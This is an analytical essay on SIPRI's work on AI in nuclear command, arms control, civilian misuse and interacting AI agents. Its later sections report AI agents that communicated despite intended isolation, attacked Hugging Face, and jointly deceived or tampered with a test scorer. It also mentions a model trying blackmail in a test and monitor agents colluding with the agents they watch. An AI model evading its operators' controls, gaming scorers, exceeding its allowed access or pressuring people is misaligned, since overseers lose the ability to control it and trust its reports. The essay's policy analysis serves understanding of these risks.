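There is a serious case that AI could give leaders more time in a nuclear crisis. Software can examine far more sensor data than a human crew and may notice an attack, or an innocent explanation for an alarm, sooner. One can also read the Petrov incident as an argument for better machines, since a faulty warning system caused the alarm.

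SIPRI's researchers accept part of this. Su and colleagues write that faster processing could give decision makers more time to respond, and devote a section of their October report to using AI to reduce nuclear risk. But they focus mostly on the dangers, and the strongest reason for this is in their discussion of launch on warning. A state can adopt that posture only if it has a credible warning system. If AI makes warning more reliable, governments may use the extra minutes to deliberate, or they may feel confident enough to put missiles on higher alert, and the technical improvement does not determine which they do.

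Chernavskikh and Palayer also argue that AI, "at least for now", cannot exercise doubt or weigh the moral consequences of escalation. They were judging the systems of mid-2025, and better models may weaken this argument. The shortage of data on nuclear crises is a more lasting objection, because better models will not supply the missing data. On present evidence, the case for using AI is fairly strong for detecting and tracking objects but weak for judging an adversary's intentions.

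### Beyond a promise of human control

Governments have mostly responded by pledging to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. More than 60 countries, including Pakistan, endorsed the same language at the 2024 REAIM summit. China did not, but in November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have taken no clear official position.

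The pledge is worth having, but no state has fully specified which actions count as critical. A government could let software assess an attack warning and rank the response options, give a president a few minutes to approve one, and still claim to have kept the pledge.

*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, March 2025) proposes a two-tier approach, similar in structure to the one under discussion for autonomous weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states would accept the general commitment to human control. They would then tell one another which nuclear-related systems worry them most and agree on technical red lines for AI in particular command or delivery systems. National rules would cover conventional systems that affect nuclear weapons, such as missile defences and underwater surveillance. Like-minded states could begin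 by agreeing how to test military AI and how to stage simulated attacks on it. Hotlines, joint centres for AI incidents and exchanges of test results would come later.

The October report focuses more on what individual governments mean by control. It examines what states have published about the steps that lead to a nuclear decision. In India, for example, only a political council can authorize nuclear use, with advice from an executive council. American commands nominate and vet targets long before a crisis. Governments could use this breakdown to discuss the steps at which a person must act and what that person needs to know. The report also recommends that nuclear-armed states identify the attributes of AI systems they find destabilizing, and start with modest goals they can reach soon.

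Verification is the main obstacle to all of this. In March, Su and colleagues judged that giving inspectors the access they would need was practically impossible. Their red lines would therefore also be promises, though more precise ones, which makes a breach easier to recognize if the facts come out. They also report a political objection from some non-nuclear states, which see talk of reducing nuclear risk as a way of making the possession of nuclear weapons seem normal.

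### The China–USA talks

The two largest AI powers have since begun to build one of the mechanisms on the March list. Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and their governments planned a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a technical dialogue by the end of November. In SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), Saalman and Su compare this with the two Biden–Xi summits at which AI came up. Foreign ministry officials dominated those summits, which took place on the margins of regional meetings. In 2026 the leaders held dedicated summits, and trade officials and technology executives played a larger part. Saalman and Su think this made it possible to discuss more concrete mechanisms.

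The same change limits what the talks can do about nuclear weapons. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue that September within their trade consultations. The planned hotline is for serious incidents involving either side's AI models, but it could still help in a nuclear crisis. If an AI system broke into a network that served nuclear forces, a quick message that no government had ordered the attack might prevent a dangerous misreading. The other side would have to believe the message, which depends on trust built beforehand.

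There is little sign yet of a working system. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a dialogue there to share testing methods and create the channel.

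Afterwards, Bessent instead said that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This is the same kind of pledge as the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but broader, and it does not define "involved". He did not mention a technical session in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), so it remains unclear whether the dialogue met by its deadline. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

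## Civilian AI, responsible innovation and AI safety

Companies build most of the strongest AI models, the kind at issue in the China–USA talks, for civilian customers. Boulanin wrote about responsible AI research for SIPRI in 2020. Explaining the much larger project with UNODA in April 2023, he told SIPRI that states could not deal with the misuse of civilian technology on their own, but that AI developers understood the technology best and could serve as "a first line of defence". Earlier research by SIPRI and UNODA had found that many developers were unaware of the risks or did not know how to address them.

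### Teaching students about misuse

The three-year project gave priority to science and engineering students and their teachers, because the students would go on to build AI systems themselves.

UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) describes several of the student workshops. Eighteen master's and doctoral students from 13 countries, including China, India and Iran, met in Tallinn in February 2024, and another 18 from 11 countries met in Lisbon that June. Over two days they learned how peaceful research can create security risks, then worked through scenarios in which some looked for ways to misuse a technology and others tried to stop them. They needed no background in ethics or security.

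SIPRI and UNODA held five such workshops. If the others were about the same size, all five together reached fewer than 100 students, so the project's wider effect depends on its teaching material. UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025), whose first author is Boulanin, explains how decisions about developing and releasing research affect the risk of misuse. It includes activities that professors can use in technical classes, where students seldom encounter the subject.

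Boulanin and his UNODA counterpart, Charles Ovink, also produced a ten-part podcast, beginning with UNODA's *Not so peaceful technology?*. Their guests disagreed about what matters most. The linguist Emily Bender discussed the hype around large language models. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind explained how his company looks for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, described how its members test their models for misuse. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023 to work together on safety.

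### The 2025 report on civilian AI

SIPRI published the project's main research output, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, in November 2025. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) drew on the views of more than 200 experts. They had held seven dialogues with mixed groups and six closed roundtables with companies, and had also met with students and professors.

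They sort the risks by how the harm occurs. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a technology in a harmful way that its makers did not intend. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, for example, a fake recording appeared in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. He lost to a Russia-friendly rival. Experts still disagree about whether the recording changed the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia helped make it. Even when misuse has clearly occurred, its effect on international security can be hard to measure.

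Accidental harm can come from a system that fails or from one that works as intended. The authors' main example is the build-up of chatbot errors online, which makes it harder for people to know what is true. After a crippling cyberattack, a public that no longer trusted official information might blame the wrong country and demand retaliation. The authors also class loss of control as accidental harm, because an AI system could become able to evade human control without anyone intending it.

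Structural risks come from the general progress of AI. If companies publish the data and algorithms behind their strongest models, armed forces and criminals can use them, perhaps to turn commercial drones into weapons. If companies keep the data and algorithms secret, countries that feel left behind may respond with trade measures or new weapons. The authors find both outcomes plausible and do not say which policy is safer.

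The authors asked a group of invited experts to rate their concern about different kinds of misuse from 0 to 5. Political misuse ranked highest, but more of the experts thought generative AI had transformed cyberattacks than political misuse. These ratings show what the experts believed more reliably than they show how dangerous each threat is. The authors note that AI researchers tend to stress what a new model can do, while biosecurity specialists point out that making a biological weapon also takes money, skill and intent. AI also had little apparent effect on the 2024 elections. The authors attribute this partly to precautions by companies and governments, which is possible but hard to test.

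### What developers do

Large AI companies look for dangerous capabilities mainly through benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a standard set of questions, on a subject such as virology, that shows how much a model knows. It is quick to run, but the score is misleading if the questions were in the model's training data. In red-teaming, experts or other AI systems try to draw harmful answers from the model and find ways around its safeguards. This is more thorough but costs more, and the testers may not think of what real users will try. OpenAI expected people to use its early models for malware and political propaganda, but found that people also used them to advertise a dubious medical product and act out racist fantasies.

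Companies then filter what models produce, restrict who may use them and watch for abuse. Boston Dynamics, which makes walking robots, developed a way to detect when someone has armed one. Several large companies told the authors that such measures had stopped many forms of misuse. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the companies themselves, some of it in private meetings. Outside experts want the companies to publish more about their tests. The companies reply that publishing details would help attackers, and prefer to share them with one another and with government institutes.

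Small companies said they rarely made preventing misuse a priority, lacked staff to assess it, and asked for simple checklists. Universities often have review boards, but researchers, especially junior ones, do not always consult them before publishing, and academic careers reward speed more than caution. The authors suggest several compromises between publishing everything and publishing nothing. For example, one group of scientists showed that drug-discovery software could design toxic molecules but left out the details of their method.

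Most of this evidence comes from companies and universities in rich countries. It supports the authors' finding that practice has improved unevenly, but it cannot show how much misuse the improvements have prevented.

### Competition and the case for government action

Companies may abandon voluntary caution when they face competition. The authors' own evidence supports this objection. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT reportedly led Google and Anthropic to release their models sooner, and many safety staff later left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough. In 2025 Meta and YouTube announced looser restrictions on their AI systems, around the time the new US administration was attacking safety rules as an obstacle to innovation.

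Boulanin and his co-authors reply that responsible innovation is a collective action problem. Suppose two companies would each like to spend three more months testing a model. If only one does so, its rival may take the market, so both release early. A rule that applies to both would let each company wait without risking its market to the other. They therefore conclude that self-governance is not enough and that governments need to set minimum standards and coordinate them internationally.

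This is a good answer, but their formal recommendations to states are milder than it requires. They ask governments to:

- encourage universities to teach responsible innovation, or remove obstacles to it
- build facilities for independent testing, on the model of the national AI safety institutes
- help companies, especially small ones, to assess risks.

Teaching and practical help are useful to developers who lack knowledge or staff, but they do little about a large company that understands a risk and releases its model anyway. Independent testing comes closer to addressing that problem, since a government cannot enforce a safety standard without some way to check compliance. Proposing measures that states could begin without a new treaty or international agency is understandable given relations between the United States and China, but it leaves much of the competition problem unsolved.

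The EU has gone further. The authors correctly describe its code of practice for general-purpose models as voluntary and without financial penalties, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now fine providers of such models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The minimum standards the authors wanted therefore have more force in Europe than when they wrote.

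### When AI agents interact

In October 2025 the programme turned to AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, use tools and may interact with other agents. They pose a danger that tests of a single system can miss. Boulanin, Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva, a specialist in military spending and arms production at the institute, wrote a SIPRI essay on the subject, funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation.

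Older autonomous systems followed known rules. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same instruction on different occasions, so its behaviour is already hard to predict. When agents interact, each one's output becomes part of another's situation, and a test of one agent alone does not reproduce this. The essay describes several ways in which a group could cause harm although each member seemed safe:

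- Agents may coordinate badly. If several run a laboratory together and disagree about a safety procedure, they could release a pathogen.
- They may have conflicting goals. Two states' cyber agents could each learn that aggression works best, and drive each other into a serious conflict.
- A group may develop abilities that no member has, as an ant colony does. Agents could learn together how to get around the safeguards on each of them.

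Attackers could also trick one agent into passing false instructions or a computer virus to others.

The essay's evidence is uneven. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and helped cause a 15-minute fall in US shares that cost about a trillion dollars. That was a real interaction failure, though between much simpler programs. A test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail company officials is less relevant, because it tested only one agent. An experiment in which groups of language models formed their own social conventions fits the argument better, but the conventions did no harm.

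The authors ask for neutral test environments where agents from different companies can interact, since no existing framework required or enabled companies to test such interactions. They also suggest controlling agents' access to communication networks, giving each agent a unique identity and agreeing on how agents should communicate. Some agents could monitor others, though the monitors might collude with the agents they watch. They also want a "social contract" of rules for how agents behave. They urge governments and companies to consider whether to use agents at all in sensitive fields such as defence and the life sciences.

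In the SIPRI webinar *Governing the Peace and Security Risks of AI Agent Interactions*, Boulanin discussed the essay's subject with speakers from Google DeepMind and two research centres. He returned to it in February 2026 at the third REAIM summit, in Spain. According to SIPRI, he considered whether agents create fundamentally new problems for international security and which concerns policymakers should put first. SIPRI's account does not include his answers.

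### The incident of July 2026

The essay called agentic AI "still in its infancy" and limited to fairly simple tasks, such as booking flights. Nine months later, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates advanced AI, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents ran large joint projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

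The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material, and a small part of the agents' activity was missing from the records. These limits affect the details more than the main finding, since METR had over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files.

Boulanin and his co-authors identified the right mechanism but underestimated how far the technology had come, although they warned that the time for action might be short. Together the agents did things that none could have done alone, which testing a single agent would not have revealed. The incident also supports controlling agents' access to communication networks, but shows that this is difficult, because OpenAI had already intended to keep these agents apart.

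The essay put much of its emphasis on testing agents from different companies together, but the agents involved in July all came from one company, which could have studied their interactions without waiting for an international framework. The essay's proposed social contract would need to limit cooperation as well as encourage it, because these agents cooperated very well on a project that their operators had not approved.

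METR has since asked companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This is similar to the 2025 report's request that companies make outside evaluation easier.

### The programme's place in AI safety

Much of the AI safety field focuses on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, and the catastrophes it might cause. Boulanin's programme approaches the same models from an arms control perspective, which is reflected in its chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook 2026.

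One of the programme's themes is how the UN divides its work on AI. Bruun and colleagues explain that the UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance deal only with non-military uses, while other bodies discuss military AI. A civilian drone or language model that someone turns into a weapon doesn't fit well into either category. In their 2025 report, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink recommend that the panel keep peace and security as a standing item on its agenda. The programme works on both civilian and military AI, which is probably its most distinctive contribution, since few diplomats have a mandate to do so.

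The chapter gives a neutral account of the dispute over the AI Action Summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Two earlier summits had concentrated on the safety of frontier AI, but the French organizers gave more attention to access, jobs and the environment. Some participants saw this as a retreat, and complained that Yoshua Bengio was not on the official programme to present the major scientific report on AI safety that he had led. Others had long thought that advanced AI received too much attention, and welcomed discussion of energy use and of how poorly models work outside the English-speaking world. Sixty-two states signed the final declaration, including China but not the United Kingdom or the United States.

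Bruun and colleagues call the EU's code of practice an important tool because it gives companies a common way to assess risks. It requires developers of the most capable models to consider four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer control, modify or shut down a model. By January 2026 most major Western developers had signed. Meta had refused, xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese company had signed.

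The code treats loss of control as a risk that companies should assess routinely. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink were more hesitant in November 2025, calling the scenario "highly contested". They reported both the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that it was becoming more plausible and the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that progress would probably slow. They accepted that loss of control could, in some circumstances, cause harm on a global scale, but did not estimate its likelihood. Speaking for himself at a UN event in October 2024, Boulanin named political misuse, accidents caused by design failures, and physical risks such as those from military robots. UNODA's summary of his remarks does not mention loss of control.

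He and his co-authors argue that governments do not need to settle this disagreement because they can address present and speculative risks at the same time. Many safety practices do address both, but money and expert staff are limited. The report cites an estimate that charitable funders spent $110–130 million in 2024 on work about speculative existential risks, and notes complaints that this draws researchers away from present harms. Governments will face the same choice between present and speculative risks when they set their budgets.

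Groups that regard catastrophe as the main danger often want much stronger measures. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues for prohibiting AI that could wipe out humanity. The former British defence secretary Des Browne also favours a ban, and warns in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (Browne, 2026) that there would be no second chance to avoid extinction. Responsible innovation assumes that developers can make a technology acceptably safe while they build it, and supporters of a ban doubt this.

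METR differs from SIPRI mainly in that it examines models directly. In 2025 it assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5 or its near successors posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). SIPRI works from open sources and consultation, so it can explain to diplomats what a test result means for relations between states but relies on others to produce that result.

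The two approaches overlap considerably in practice. Both favour independent testing and more openness from companies, and they share people and funders. Dafoe, the podcast guest from Google DeepMind, helped devise the division into misuse, accidents and structural risks that the 2025 report uses, and he set up the foundation that paid for the essay on agents. The programme is closer to the AI safety field than its cautious language suggests, so its agreement with people in that field is not wholly independent evidence.

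The July incident also weakens the report's distinction between known and speculative risks, because evasion of human control is no longer only hypothetical. For several days the agents got around controls their operators had placed on them. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot", though it fell far short of the permanent loss of control that Browne fears.

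At his next announced event, on 16 December, Boulanin will moderate the second of two webinars on AI and quantum computing. It will discuss how security measures in research and innovation could reduce the risks. SIPRI's announcement, *Governing the Risks at the Intersection of AI and Quantum Computing* (2026), lists Blanchard, Boulanin's co-author on agents, as a speaker from the Alan Turing Institute. This suggests that Blanchard may have left the programme.
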